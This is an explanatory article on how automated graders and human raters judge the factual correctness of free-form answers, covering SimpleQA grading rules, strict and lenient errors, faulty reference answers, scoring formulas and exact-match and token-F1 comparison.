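# How automated graders judge the factual correctness of open-ended answers

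## What an automated grader has to decide

An automated grader is a program or language model that decides whether a free-form answer to a factual question is right. Researchers also call it a judge, autorater, evaluator or verifier. Developers of AI systems compare models on fixed sets of questions called benchmarks, and they rely on graders because benchmarks often contain thousands of questions and human grading is slow and expensive. A model's reported score of 60 percent correct is therefore usually based on a grader's decisions, including its mistakes.

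Grading involves a question, a reference answer (the answer or answers that the question set records as correct), a response (the text that the system under test produced) and a verdict, usually correct, incorrect or not attempted. Wei, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) of OpenAI described SimpleQA, a benchmark of 4,326 short questions, in *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models*. In an example from SimpleQA, the question is which Dutch player scored in open play against Argentina at the 2022 men's World Cup, and the reference answer is Wout Weghorst. The table applies SimpleQA's rules to five responses. The exact answer and the more specific one are the benchmark's own samples, and the other three are illustrations.

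| Response | Type | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| "Wout Weghorst" | Exact answer | Correct |
| "It was the striker Weghorst" | Paraphrase | Correct |
| "Wout Weghorst scored at 83' and 90+11' in that game" | More specific answer | Correct |
| "Probably Wout Weghorst, but I would check" | Hedged guess | Correct |
| "Virgil van Dijk, the captain, headed in a late equaliser" | Fluent wrong answer | Incorrect |

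Only the exact answer is trivial to grade. To accept the paraphrase, a grader must recognise that a surname is enough. The more specific answer adds two goal times that are not in the reference. If it had given the 12th and 40th minutes instead, a grader with only the name to compare against would have had no basis for marking it wrong. The hedged guess is correct because Wei and colleagues permit guessing as long as the response contains the whole reference answer and nothing that contradicts it. Another of their samples, which names Weghorst but adds that van Dijk may also have scored, is incorrect despite the hedging. "I don't know" counts as not attempted.

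The style of a fluent wrong answer doesn't show that it is wrong. Kamalloo, Dziri and colleagues describe a real case in *Evaluating Open-Domain Question Answering in the Era of Large Language Models* (2023). OpenAI's InstructGPT model was asked who won the Oscar for best actor in 1975, and it wrote a detailed answer naming Jack Nicholson. They judged the answer wrong because Nicholson won in 1976. But he won for a film released in 1975, so the verdict depends on how one reads the question.

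### Why open-ended answers are harder to grade than multiple choice

In a multiple-choice test, the grader compares one letter with another. Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, formally define grading without options as deciding whether a response belongs to the question's set of correct answers. If the set has one member, the grader can compare strings. Most questions have many correct answers, because the same point can be worded in many ways, and nobody can list them all.

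Multiple choice avoids the problem by showing the system one correct answer among several wrong ones, but picking out a correct answer is easier than producing one. To find out how much easier, Chandak and colleagues trained a small language model to choose the right option without seeing the question. It scored 39 percent on MMLU, a widely used exam benchmark where blind guessing gives 25 percent, and 41 percent on the harder MMLU-Pro, where guessing gives 10 percent. These results do not prove that models use clues in the options when they can also see the question. In a second experiment, on a set of mathematics problems, multiple-choice results agreed poorly with the correctness of the same model's free-form solutions. In 85 percent of the disagreements, the model got credit on multiple choice although its free-form solution was wrong.

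A grader that has a reference answer can check whether a response means the same as the reference, instead of the harder, broader question of whether it is in the set of correct answers. This usually helps, but it fails when correct answers differ in substance. *How Correct Is Your Answer?* (Yotkova, Kastreva and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a request to name three cities in Europe, to which two correct responses may have no city in common.

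Yotkova and colleagues sort responses into eight classes and rank them by quality. Exact, equivalent and alternative correct answers rank highest, followed by correct answers with accurate additions, partial answers, answers that combine the right fact with a false one, and finally invalid and contradictory answers. They accept that some applications might reasonably rank partial answers above answers with accurate additions. A grader that marks responses only as correct or incorrect has to set a cutoff on this scale, so two graders can put a response in the same class and still disagree on the verdict because their cutoffs differ.

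### Correctness, faithfulness and quality

Many systems answer from documents that a search tool supplies. A response from such a system is correct if it is true and answers the question, and faithful if the supplied documents support what it asserts. A response can be correct without being faithful. *Evaluating Correctness and Faithfulness of Instruction-Following Models for Question Answering* (2023) gives the example of a question about where the band One Direction comes from. The reference answer was London, England. OpenAI's GPT-3.5 answered London and added Mullingar, a town in Ireland. The addition was also true, but nothing in the supplied passages supported it, so the response was correct but only partly faithful.

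Conversely, a response that accurately repeats an error in its source is faithful to that source but false. *Orbit AI* (2026), a study of question-answering agents for businesses, points out that a response which properly acknowledges missing evidence may be faithful and still leave an answerable question unanswered.

The distinction changes which model looks best. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) scored Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash at 69.9 percent for staying within a given document and OpenAI's o3 at 36.2 percent. On factual questions that the models had to answer from memory, o3 scored 57.1 percent and Gemini 2.5 Flash 30.7 percent. A "factuality" score is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which of these the grader measured.

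A response can also be faithful to its source while saying almost nothing. For example, a system asked what a report gives as the main advantages and disadvantages of wind energy might reply that wind energy is renewable and clean but has some challenges. The report supports every word of this reply, but the reader learns little from it. Cheng and colleagues therefore added a separate check of whether a response addresses the request, and they count any response that doesn't as inaccurate.

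General quality is a third property, covering style, clarity and organisation. In *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad, Based on AI Attempting the Exam* (2025), language models sat the written test for membership of Poland's National Board of Appeal. The examining committee found their style and language exceptionally good, but none of them produced a consistent and logically sound judgment based on the appropriate legal provisions, and some cited statutes that do not exist. A grader that rewards good writing would have passed answers that a lawyer could not use.

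### Open-domain and multi-hop questions

An open-domain question, such as "What was the city of Beijing previously known as?", is a factual question that comes without a passage containing the answer. The system may answer from memory or search a large source such as Wikipedia. No passage limits the range of sensible answers, as it would in a reading test. The reference answer to the Beijing question is Peking, but Kamalloo and colleagues point out that Jicheng, a much older name, is also right. A grader that treats the reference list as complete will reject Jicheng.

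A multi-hop question requires the system to combine two or more facts. Yang, Qi and colleagues (2018), who built the dataset *HotpotQA* from pairs of Wikipedia articles, give the example of asking when the singer and songwriter of Radiohead was born. The system must first identify Thom Yorke, whom they call the bridge entity, and then find his date of birth. In a sample of 100 of their questions, 42 had this chained form. Benchmark builders can also produce such questions mechanically. For example, Cheng and colleagues turn a question about John Lennon's birthplace into one about the birthplace of Yoko Ono's spouse.

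Multi-hop questions are harder to grade because the reference usually records only the final answer, not the steps that lead to it. A response that names the wrong singer but happens to give Yorke's birthday still matches the reference date. The risk is largest for yes-or-no questions. Yang and colleagues included some, such as whether Iron Maiden and AC/DC come from the same country, and a system that knows nothing about either band can guess the answer half the time. A verdict of correct on a multi-hop question therefore applies only to the final answer, unless the grader was told to check the reasoning too.

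### Strict and lenient errors

To find out how often a grader is wrong, researchers have people judge the same responses. Each person's decision is a human label, and it serves as the standard. The grader can then depart from the standard in two ways. A strict error is a correct response that the grader marks incorrect, and a lenient error is an incorrect response that it marks correct. Suppose that people have labelled 20 responses:

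| | Human label: correct | Human label: incorrect |
|---|---|---|
| Grader: correct | 9 | 1 (lenient error) |
| Grader: incorrect | 3 (strict errors) | 7 |
| Total | 12 | 8 |

Sensitivity is the share of correct responses that the grader marks correct, here 9 out of 12, or 75 percent. Specificity is the share of incorrect responses that it marks incorrect, here 7 out of 8, or 87.5 percent. The grader and the people agree on 16 of the 20 responses. The true accuracy of the system under test is 12 out of 20, or 60 percent, but the grader marks only 10 out of 20 responses correct, or 50 percent. Strict errors lower the reported score and lenient errors raise it, so they can cancel out and make the reported score equal the true accuracy by chance.

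*Beyond Case Law*, a 2026 study of answers to legal questions about statutes, provides a real table of this kind. A language model's verdicts agreed with human labels on 88.3 percent of responses, with strict errors on 10.8 percent and lenient errors on 0.9 percent. Sensitivity works out at 85 percent and specificity at about 97 percent. Despite this agreement, the grader's score was 62.1 percent, about ten points below the 72 percent of answers that people judged correct, in part because the grader rejected answers that were accurate but less specific than the reference.

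A grader's overall accuracy does not show which kind of error it makes more often. The 2026 paper *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* compared 60 combinations of model, prompt and rating scale, and these graders were right 96.5 percent of the time on average. Replacing one grading model with another changed accuracy by an average of 1.2 percentage points but leniency by 23.2 points.

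### The families of grader and their origins

Graders fall into four broad families. Text-comparison graders measure how closely the wording of the response matches the reference. Equivalence models are smaller models trained on human-labelled pairs to judge whether two answers mean the same thing. LLM graders are large language models that receive the question, the response and usually the reference, and return a verdict. Evidence-checking graders retrieve documents and check the response against them, which helps when the reference is missing or incomplete.

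Human assessors did the grading at first. In 1999 the Text REtrieval Conference (TREC), a series of evaluations run by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, added a question-answering track. Voorhees and Tice (2000), in *Building a Question Answering Test Collection*, call it the first large-scale evaluation of question-answering systems not tied to a single domain. They found that assessors legitimately disagreed about whether a response answered the question, but that the comparison between systems remained stable. They also found that judgments of answers are hard to reuse, a problem that persists. In document retrieval, an assessor judges a numbered document once, and the judgment holds for every later system that returns it. Answers have no such numbers, and a new system can phrase an old answer in words that no assessor has seen.

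Researchers tried to cover the new phrasings automatically. One method stored the accepted answers as patterns, templates that match several spellings at once. Another was Qaviar, a program that Breck, Burger and colleagues presented in *How to Evaluate Your Question Answering System Every Day*. It accepted a response that contained a large enough share of the important words in the answer key. On 37,927 responses from the TREC track, Qaviar accepted 93.6 percent of those that assessors had marked correct and 6.6 percent of those they had marked incorrect. Because incorrect responses outnumbered correct ones by more than five to one, about 28 percent of the responses it accepted were wrong, by the published counts. The test was also lenient, because the annotator who wrote the answer key had looked at the TREC responses. Breck and colleagues acknowledged this and meant the tool for daily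 development work, not for deciding which system was best.

Reading-comprehension datasets such as SQuAD (2016) made string matching the norm in the 2010s. Their answers were short spans of a given passage, so a system that understood the passage would often return the exact words of the reference answer. Open-domain benchmarks adopted the same method, but it became unreliable when language models began to answer in sentences. On 301 open-domain questions, Kamalloo and colleagues found that InstructGPT, answering without worked examples, scored 12.6 percent by exact matching and 71.4 percent by human judgment.

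They also tried InstructGPT as the grader, giving it a short prompt with the question, the reference and the response. The score rose to 77.1 percent, which was now too high, partly because the grader accepted long answers with invented details. In 2023 they saw no substitute for human evaluation. Two years later, Chandak and colleagues found that recent models, even small ones, agreed with human graders almost as well as the humans agreed with each other, if the models had a reference answer. They added that the same test would have gone much worse two years earlier.

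*A Tale of Two Error Categories* (Ilia and Aziz, 2026) surveyed 67 papers from 2020 to 2026 on measuring uncertainty in generated text, a field that depends on knowing which responses are correct. LLM graders were the most common, used in 26 papers, although many others relied on word overlap or exact matching. Of the 61 papers that used an automated grader, only 14 had checked it against human labels.

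## Setting the rules for a correct answer and checking the references

Human labelers and the grader must use the same rules for what counts as correct before their labels can be compared. Several benchmarks start from the scheme that Wei and colleagues wrote for SimpleQA. As in the Weghorst example, a response is incorrect if it contradicts the reference answer, even tentatively. A response that doesn't contradict the reference is correct if it contains the whole answer, and counts as not attempted if it leaves out some or all of it.

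### Missing detail, extra detail and lists of guesses

These definitions leave a good deal to judgment, so Wei and colleagues added worked examples. One question asks for the names of Barack Obama's children, and the reference is Malia and Sasha. "Malia" on its own is graded incorrect, but adding an admission of not knowing the other name changes the grade to not attempted. A response that gives no names but states that Obama has three children is graded incorrect, even though the number was not part of the question.

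A response may omit details that the question already implies. If the question asks which city OpenAI has its headquarters in, "San Francisco" is enough, even if the reference adds California. A response may also omit details that the question doesn't require. For example, one question asks in which episode of *Grey's Anatomy* two characters legally married, and the reference gives the season, episode number and title. Either the title alone or the season and episode number is enough. Misspelled names pass if it is clear whom they refer to.

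Extra detail is harder to grade. Wei and colleagues accept it only if it is accurate, but a grader often cannot check this, as with Weghorst's goal times. *SimpleQA Verified* (Haas, Yona and colleagues, 2025), a corrected subset of 1,000 SimpleQA questions, uses a narrower rule. Its grader considers only the part of the response that directly answers the question, and ignores everything else unless it contradicts the reference. A response that names Obama's daughters correctly but gets both birthdays wrong is therefore marked correct. Graders can apply this rule more consistently, but the score then shows only whether the system found the requested fact, not whether everything it wrote was true.

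The same rule is enough to grade most responses that correct the question. For example, one question asks who was governor of Assam from 16 February to 27 May 1949. The reference is Sri Prakasa, and one response names him but adds that he stayed in office until May 1950. The grader can mark this response correct without checking the end date, because the name matches. A response that rejects the question outright, for instance by stating that Obama has no children, contradicts the reference and is incorrect.

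A system can also list several candidate answers to raise the chance that one is right. Wei and colleagues mark a response that offers three possible pairs of names for Obama's daughters as incorrect, even though the first pair is right. Haas and colleagues grade the candidate that the response finally commits to, and mark the response as not attempted if it never commits to one, so that listing guesses gets no credit. Marking it as not attempted is still milder than marking it as incorrect, because an incorrect response lowers SimpleQA's main score more.

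### Refusals and invented excuses

Some refusals go beyond "I don't know" and make claims about the world. Ko, Chae and colleagues (2025), in *KoSimpleQA*, a benchmark of 938 questions about Korean culture, give the example of a question about the first non-Italian to receive the International Puccini Award, for which the reference answer is the singer Sumi Jo. One response said it was difficult to give a name because there were no clear records. The original SimpleQA grader marked this as not attempted, but Ko and colleagues mark it incorrect because the claim about records is false. A grader can apply their rule without outside knowledge, because a sound reference answer implies that a record exists.

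Haas and colleagues use a different rule. Their examples of "not attempted" include a response that it cannot find any information about the number of Obama's children. One could reconcile the two rules by separating "I can't find it", which describes the system, from "no record exists", which describes the world. Refusals are often worded somewhere between the two, so a rule book needs examples of both.

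Ko and colleagues also mark irrelevant answers and gibberish as incorrect. One of their questions asks for the courtesy name of a Joseon-era painter, and one response identified the wrong painter and gave no courtesy name. The original grader had marked this response as not attempted because it gave no courtesy name to compare with the reference answer. In a test on one model's output, the revised instructions raised the grader's agreement with human experts on whether a response was incorrect or not attempted from 75.27 to 97.58 percent. This shows that a grader can follow the stricter rules, but not whether those rules are right for another benchmark.

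### How close a number must be

Wei and colleagues require a number to be correct to the last significant figure of the reference. If the reference is 120k, 115k and 124k are correct and 113k is not. One of their own examples breaks this rule by accepting 1.75 for a height of 1.73 metres. The tolerance also depends on how the reference is written. A reference of 8,282 allows no error, while one of 8,300 would allow about 50 either way.

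Haas and colleagues replaced the rule with an explicit range, which they write into each numeric reference. They choose the range by the kind of number:

| Kind of number | Tolerance | Share of numeric references |
|---|---|---|
| Counts up to 50, and values that are exact by nature | None | 44% |
| Measurements and common counts from 51 to 10,000 | About 1% | 42% |
| Very large quantities, above 10,000 | About 5% | 6% |
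| Identifiers, codes and data errors | No range, because they are not quantities | 8% |

For example, the reference for the number of UN Volunteers who served in 2019 became 8,282 with an acceptable range of 8,199 to 8,365, so a response of 8,333, previously incorrect, is now correct. Adding the ranges alone raised the score of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro from 56.5 to 58.4 percent on the same questions. This 1.9-point gain is larger than many of the gaps between competing models.

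The scheme has minor flaws. One question asks for the exact number of visitors to Edinburgh Castle in 2018, and the reference is 2,111,578. The accepted range begins at 2,006,000, so a response could be wrong by more than 100,000 visitors and still pass. The allowed error also jumps at 10,000. Under the table's percentages, it is 99 for a count of 9,900 and 505 for a count of 10,100. Anyone adopting the scheme should check the ranges against the wording of each question. Under both rule books, vague responses such as "more than 50k" are still graded as not attempted, because they neither confirm nor contradict the reference.

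### Rules from quiz contests

People who run quiz competitions have argued about acceptable answers for decades, with prizes at stake. Li, Mondal and colleagues (2024) took the rules in *PEDANTS* from National Academic Quiz Tournaments, an American company that runs school and college contests, from the television show *Jeopardy!*, and from a competition for question-answering programs. They dropped rules that only make sense for spoken answers, such as those on pronunciation. To find which of the remaining rules mattered for machines, they read 200 cases in which people and an existing equivalence model disagreed, and looked for quiz rules that explained the disagreement. This gave them seven rules, which they also used to train a small grader. The examples in the table come from an earlier version of the work, *CFMatch* (Li, Mondal and colleagues, 2024).

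| Rule | Accepted | Rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Well-known aliases count | "Katherine Maria Mulgrew" for Kate Mulgrew | "Department of Mobile Vehicles" for DMV |
| Numbers must be exact unless the question asks for an approximation | "1945" for 2 September 1945, when the question asks for the year | "18 feet" for a giraffe's height of 16–20 feet |
| Less detail is fine if the essential part is there | "Alexander Fleming" for Scottish physician Alexander Fleming | "The Late Show" for The Late Late Show with James Corden |
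| More detail is fine if it contradicts nothing | "August 3, 2009" for 2009 | "Beetle and formicidae" for beetle |
| Meaning matters, not shared words | "Solar energy from sun" for solar radiation from sun | "Group B" for group A |
| Irrelevant or inaccurate answers fail | | The founding of the Premier League, for the first Super Bowl |
| Correct answers missing from the list count | "2022" for 2015 and 2017, as a year in which the Golden State Warriors won the title | |

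Some of these rules conflict with those of SimpleQA Verified. In the giraffe example, Li and colleagues treat the range as the answer, so a single figure inside it is wrong, whereas SimpleQA Verified treats a range as a tolerance and accepts any figure inside it. A grader given "16–20 feet" without explanation can't determine which rule to apply.

The grading rules also differ on vague questions. Li and colleagues mark "2021" as a wrong answer to when Joe Biden became president, because the reference is 20 January 2021. Wei and colleagues avoided this dispute by requiring their question writers to ask "what year" or "what date" instead of "when", and "which city" or "which company" instead of "where". This is the better solution if the questions can still be edited. For an existing set, the grader needs a rule about how much detail the question demands. "Europe" is a wrong answer to where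 the Eiffel Tower is if the reference is France, but acceptable if Europe was the intended answer.

The seventh rule, which covers correct answers missing from the list, is the hardest to apply because the grader must know the answer independently of the reference. Experienced human judges also struggle with such cases. For example, *Jeopardy!* judges rejected "endoscope" when the expected answer was "laparoscope", then later reversed the decision.

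### What each score rewards

Once the grader has sorted the responses, someone has to turn three counts into a score. Suppose that a system answers 60 of 100 questions correctly and 25 incorrectly, and does not attempt 15. It is correct on 60 percent of all questions, and on 60 out of 85, or 70.6 percent, of those it attempted. SimpleQA's main score, the F-score, is the harmonic mean of these two percentages, an average that lies nearer the lower one. With *c* correct, *i* incorrect and *n* not attempted, the formula is:

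F = 2*c* / (2*c* + 2*i* + *n*) = 120 / (120 + 50 + 15) = 64.9 percent

An incorrect response adds two to the denominator and an abstention adds one, so the F-score slightly rewards a system for abstaining when it would otherwise be wrong. Wei and colleagues show that guessing raises the expected score whenever the system has at least an even chance of being right, but their formula gives a lower threshold. Answering a question instead of abstaining adds one to the denominator, and adds two to the numerator if the answer is right. Guessing therefore raises the expected score whenever the chance of being right is greater than half the current F-score, which in this example is 32.4 percent. If the system had guessed on the 15 remaining questions and got six right, its score would have risen to 66 percent, but it would also have given nine more false answers.

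Wei and colleagues suggest an alternative without this loophole. A correct response earns one point, an abstention earns nothing, and an incorrect response loses *p* points. Guessing raises the expected score only if the chance of being right is above *p*/(1 + *p*), regardless of the current score. The table compares the choices for the same 100 responses.

| Score | Result | Guessing pays if the chance of being right is above |
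|---|---|---|
| Correct out of all questions | 60% | 0% |
| Correct out of attempted questions | 70.6% | 70.6% |
| F-score | 64.9% | 32.4% |
| Average points, *p* = 1 | 0.35 | 50% |
| Average points, *p* = 9 | −1.65 | 90% |

Plain accuracy gives a system no reason to abstain. The share correct out of attempted questions rewards abstaining too much, because a system could score 100 percent by answering only the question it is surest of. The penalty avoids both problems, but someone has to choose *p*, and Wei and colleagues concede that the choice is somewhat arbitrary. The value should depend on how much harm a false answer does compared with no answer, which differs between a trivia game and a medical reference tool.

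The choice of scoring rule can decide which system looks better. Haas and colleagues reported in 2025 that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 had an F-score of 28.3 percent and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash had 28.2 percent. Claude attempted 35.5 percent of the questions and got about 16 percent of all questions wrong. Gemini attempted 96.9 percent and got about 69 percent wrong. With a penalty of one point for each wrong answer, Claude would have averaged 0.03 points per question and Gemini −0.41. A reader who sees only the F-score would think the two were equally reliable, so a published result should include the counts of correct, wrong and unattempted answers.

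The rules on refusals directly affect these scores. If five of the 15 abstentions in the example were invented excuses, marking them incorrect, as Ko and colleagues do, would lower the F-score from 64.9 to 63.2 percent. With a penalty of nine points, the average would fall from −1.65 to −2.10.

### What goes wrong in reference answers

All of these rules assume that the reference is right. For SimpleQA, one person wrote each question and answer, a second answered the question independently, and Wei and colleagues kept only the questions on which the two agreed. A third person then answered 1,000 questions chosen at random, and the grader marked 56 of these answers incorrect. Wei and colleagues read the 56 and found that the grader had wrongly rejected 15, while another 13 were mistakes by the third person, such as giving only a year when the question also asked for the month. The other 28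 were due to real problems with the data, so they estimate the dataset's error rate at about 3 percent.

Given the sample size, the error rate could be anywhere from roughly 2 to 4 percent. It could also be higher, because the check misses any error that the third person copied from the same source. Wei and colleagues also did not check whether the grader was wrong to accept any of the 944 answers it accepted. Even at an error rate of 3 percent, a system with perfect knowledge would score only about 97 percent.

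The problems included ambiguous questions, such as one that asked for the distance between two cities without specifying driving or flying. For other questions, reputable sources disagreed, for instance on when Richard Nixon retired from the Naval Reserve. Some questions had more than one right answer. For example, John Lennon's psychedelic Rolls-Royce was on show at the Pacific National Exhibition in both 2014 and 2015.

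Older question sets contain cruder faults. TriviaQA is a large collection of questions from quiz websites, with lists of accepted aliases that came partly from Wikipedia. Ielanskyi, Schweighofer and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing Pitfalls in the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods*, had several LLM graders mark responses to it and read the 15 questions on which the graders disagreed most. Most had obvious faults in the reference or the question:

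- "Which Canadian born actor played an Irishman in The Eagle Has Landed?" The answer is Donald Sutherland, but the aliases are all for Sutherland, a county in Scotland.
- The kodkod, margay, oncilla and caracal are all types of what? The only accepted answer is "(Wild) at", apparently a damaged copy of "(Wild) cat".
- "Who became Prime Minister of Canada in November last year?" The reference is Justin Trudeau, which was right only when someone wrote the question.
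- "A Tale of Two Cities?" This is the entire question, and the reference is Charles Dickens.
- Which Scottish football team plays at Easter Road? The reference is Hibernian, but the aliases include Charles Byrne, a journalist.

Some of these faults lower the score and others raise it. A grader that compares text with the reference will reject "wild cat", which is a strict error, and accept "Charles Byrne" as the name of a football club, which is a lenient one. An LLM grader may or may not detect the fault and use its own knowledge instead. That would explain why the graders disagreed. Because Ielanskyi and colleagues looked only at the worst disagreements, their examples show the kinds of fault in TriviaQA but not how common they are.

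Other audits have found the same problems. *ECUAS$_n$* (2026), a study of systems that report their confidence, filtered TriviaQA by hand to get a clean sample of 455 questions. The filtering removed garbled questions, such as "Who first drew Mickey Mouse when ?Disney first supplied the voice?", and questions about living people whose answers had changed. Some reference answers contained offensive messages. *Diagnosing and Addressing Pitfalls in KG-RAG Datasets* (2025) examined question sets built from databases of linked facts. In one set, the reference answer to where Andy Murray started playing tennis is "2005", and the reference answer for the current president of Peru is Ollanta Humala, who left office in 2016.

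Writers can keep the answers to most questions from changing over time by specifying a date in the question. Wei and colleagues, for instance, asked for a character's partner in a given season of a series instead of just "the partner". Ko and colleagues had crowd workers write questions under similar instructions, and workers from a second company checked them. Researchers then reviewed the 1,164 questions that had passed and rejected 226, or 19 percent. Ko and colleagues report that many of the problems with clarity and timing were easy to miss without experience in language research.

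Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*, audited random samples of 250 questions from each of the reading-comprehension sets SQuAD2.0, HotpotQA and DROP. Of the 750 questions, they discarded 193 as badly written and found a wrong reference answer in only 16. Many of the discarded questions were so open that nobody could list all the acceptable answers. Others made no sense, such as "What isn't the gender income inequality in Bahrain?", where a worker had changed "is" to "isn't" so that the question would be unanswerable.

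The figure of 16 does not include questions that were only missing an alias. For example, one HotpotQA reference is "Salma Hayek Pinault". Vendrow and colleagues added "Salma Hayek" to the accepted answers but did not count the question as mislabelled, because the original entry was valid. Missing aliases matter as much as wrong entries for a grader that relies on matching text.

### How SimpleQA shrank from 4,326 questions to 1,000

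SimpleQA Verified contains less than a quarter of the original questions, but the stages in which questions were removed show that not all of the rest were faulty. The last column gives Gemini 2.5 Pro's F-score on the questions that remained after each stage, starting from 55.1 percent on the full set.

| Stage | Purpose | Removed | Left | F-score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One question per source document | Less repetition | 1,231 | 3,095 | 54.3% |
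| Remove questions with similar meaning | Less repetition | 224 | 2,871 | 54.4% |
| Remove questions with similar wording | Less repetition | 207 | 2,664 | 54.4% |
| Respect publishers' limits on AI use of their sites | Permission | 809 | 1,855 | 55.0% |
| Balance topics and answer types | Balance | 637 | 1,218 | 54.0% |
| Resolve conflicting sources, non-numeric answers | Correction | 101 | 1,117 | 56.1% |
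| Resolve conflicting sources, numeric answers | Correction | 44 | 1,073 | 56.5% |
| Add acceptable ranges to numbers | Correction | 0 | 1,073 | 58.4% |
| Drop questions that leading models all answer | Difficulty | 73 | 1,000 | 55.6% |

Haas and colleagues removed 3,326 questions, but only 145 of them, about 4 percent, because of doubts about the answer. They removed half because they repeated other questions. For example, the original set had 119 questions about when Colombian municipalities were founded. They also fixed some references and kept the question, for instance where the reference gave a full date but the question asked only for the month and year.

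The 145 questions are 12 percent of the 1,218 that Haas and colleagues checked for conflicts. This is four times the rate that Wei and colleagues had estimated, but the two figures are not comparable. Haas and colleagues had kept the questions that three leading models all answered incorrectly when they had to choose between questions at several earlier stages. A question with a wrong reference is likely to be among these, because a model that gives the right answer is marked wrong. They also removed a question with a numeric answer if any source differed from the reference by more than 5 percent, which suggests a dispute but doesn't prove that the reference is wrong. They did not check the references of the 3,108 questions they had already removed.

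The corrections raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's score by 4.4 points, from 54.0 to 58.4 percent, and removing easy questions then lowered it by 2.8. These two large changes nearly cancelled out, which makes the cleaning seem to have had no effect when only the original and final scores are compared. The selection for difficulty may also have affected the comparison between models. GPT-4o scored 3.5 points lower on the new set than on the old one, but it was one of the three models whose failures guided the selection, so its score would have fallen somewhat even if every reference had been perfect.

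### Multi-hop questions

Multi-hop questions are more prone to ambiguity because each step may have more than one reasonable answer. Zhang, Niu and colleagues (2025) tried to measure this in *A$^2$Search*. They had five models with a search tool answer nearly 50,000 training questions, 16 times each. They set aside answers that meant the same as the reference and had four other language models judge whether the retrieved evidence supported the rest. By this method, 19 percent of the questions had at least one valid alternative answer. The figure was 27.6 percent for MuSiQue, a set of questions with two to four steps.

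Language models made these judgments and may accept weak evidence, so the figures are not a count of confirmed errors. Zhang and colleagues decided how many models had to agree by comparing samples of the accepted alternatives with human judgments. The method can also miss alternatives that none of the five models found. Even if only half of the MuSiQue alternatives were sound, a grader limited to the single reference could make strict errors on about one question in seven.

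*MARCH* (2025) offers some evidence that longer chains make the problem worse. It used several language models to label MuSiQue training questions as ambiguous or not, then compared 1,000 of each. The ambiguous questions averaged 2.44 steps and the others 2.07.

The recorded steps can be faulty even when the final answer is right. *ConRAG* (2026) checked whether the entities that link the steps of each question appear in the documents meant to support them. In MuSiQue, 312 of 2,066 questions (15 percent) had at least one link that no document supported, compared with 95 of 6,785 (1.4 percent) in 2WikiMultihopQA, another multi-hop set. The check looked for matching words, so it may have counted some links as unsupported because the document used a different name. These faults matter only if the grader also checks the reasoning, because it may then reject a sound response for departing from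 steps that the documents don't support.

### Finding and repairing faults

Reading every reference is slow, so most audits begin with disagreement between models. Vendrow and colleagues gave each question to several leading models and inspected by hand any question that at least one of them got wrong. Disagreement works well for finding candidates, but it does not show which answer is right. *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (2026), an audit of cybersecurity benchmarks, flagged questions on which at least half of the models chose the same answer and the reference differed. A language model with access to authoritative sources then checked about 1,000 of them. The reference was wrong in 23.8 percent of cases and right in 65.4 percent, and most of the rest were uncertain. Replacing the flagged references with the majority answer would have introduced more than twice as many errors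 as it fixed.

Looking for disagreement between models and the reference also misses errors that they share, so the number of errors found this way is a minimum. The corrections favour the models that took part, because an auditor who inspects only responses marked incorrect can change them to correct but will never change a correct mark to incorrect. *MMLongBench-Doc-V2* (2026), a corrected set of questions about long documents, has this limitation. Its review covered questions that one system had answered confidently and got wrong. The paper acknowledges that the error rate of the whole set remains unknown and that only a random audit would establish it.

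Two samples are therefore worth checking, one of flagged questions to find errors and one of randomly chosen questions to estimate how many remain. If six of 200 randomly chosen questions had faulty references, the estimated error rate would be 3 percent, with a plausible range of about 1 to 6 percent. That is precise enough to show whether faulty references alone could explain a two-point difference between systems. The auditors will make mistakes too. Vendrow and colleagues compared 100 of their corrected mathematics questions with an earlier expert revision and found one case where an expert had replaced a right answer with a wrong one.

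Some references remain arguable after careful checking. *Evaluation of retrieval-based QA on QUEST-LOFT* (2025) studied questions that each have a set of correct answers. It combined the original references with every answer the tested systems had proposed, and sorted them into clear matches, clear failures and debatable cases. It then removed the debatable answers from both the references and the responses before scoring, so including one did not affect a system's score. Questions with debatable answers could therefore stay in the test set.

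Deleting the questions that are hardest to verify can weaken a test, because they are often the ones that distinguish good systems from mediocre ones. In MMLongBench-Doc-V2, the least trustworthy references belong to questions that require counting or listing items, which are also the hardest. About 95 of these references remain unchanged because the authors could not prove them wrong, although a capable system disagreed with them. A set with correct references can still be a poor test. *Diagnosing and Addressing Pitfalls in KG-RAG Datasets* found that 98.7 percent of the answers it checked in FreebaseQA were correct, but that many of the questions were too simple to test reasoning.

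## Grading by comparing text

Text-comparison graders cost almost nothing to run and always give the same result for the same pair of texts, but they are reliable only when a correct response is likely to repeat the reference answer's wording.

### Exact match and token F1

A program first normalises both texts so that trivial differences don't count. The usual procedure has four steps:

1. Convert all letters to lower case.
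2. Delete punctuation.
3. Delete the articles "a", "an" and "the".
4. Split the text at spaces into words, or tokens.

Exact match marks a response correct if its normalised text is identical to any of the normalised references, so "The Beatles!" matches "Beatles". Token F1 gives partial credit for shared words. Precision is the share of the response's words that are in the reference, and recall is the share of the reference's words that are in the response. Token F1 is their harmonic mean. With *s* shared words, *n* words in the response and *r* in the reference, the formula is:

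F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 2*s* / (*n* + *r*)

If a question has several references, the response is scored against each one and gets the highest score. The benchmark reports the average over all questions. The table applies both methods to a question about who directed *Inception*, with the reference "Christopher Nolan". The last column shows containment, which counts any response that includes the reference as correct.

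| Response | Right answer? | Exact match | Token F1 | Containment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Christopher Nolan." | Yes | 1 | 1 | Accepts |
| "The film was directed by Christopher Nolan" | Yes | 0 | 0.50 | Accepts |
| "Chris Nolan" | Yes | 0 | 0.50 | Rejects |
| "Jonathan Nolan" | No | 0 | 0.50 | Rejects |
| "It was not Christopher Nolan" | No | 0 | 0.57 | Accepts |

The correct sentence has six words after "the" is removed, and two of them are in the reference, so its F1 is 4/(6 + 2), or 0.5. The answer naming the director's brother gets the same score because the brothers share a surname. The denial scores higher than either because it also contains both reference words and is one word shorter than the correct sentence. No cutoff on token F1 can accept the correct sentence and reject the other two answers.

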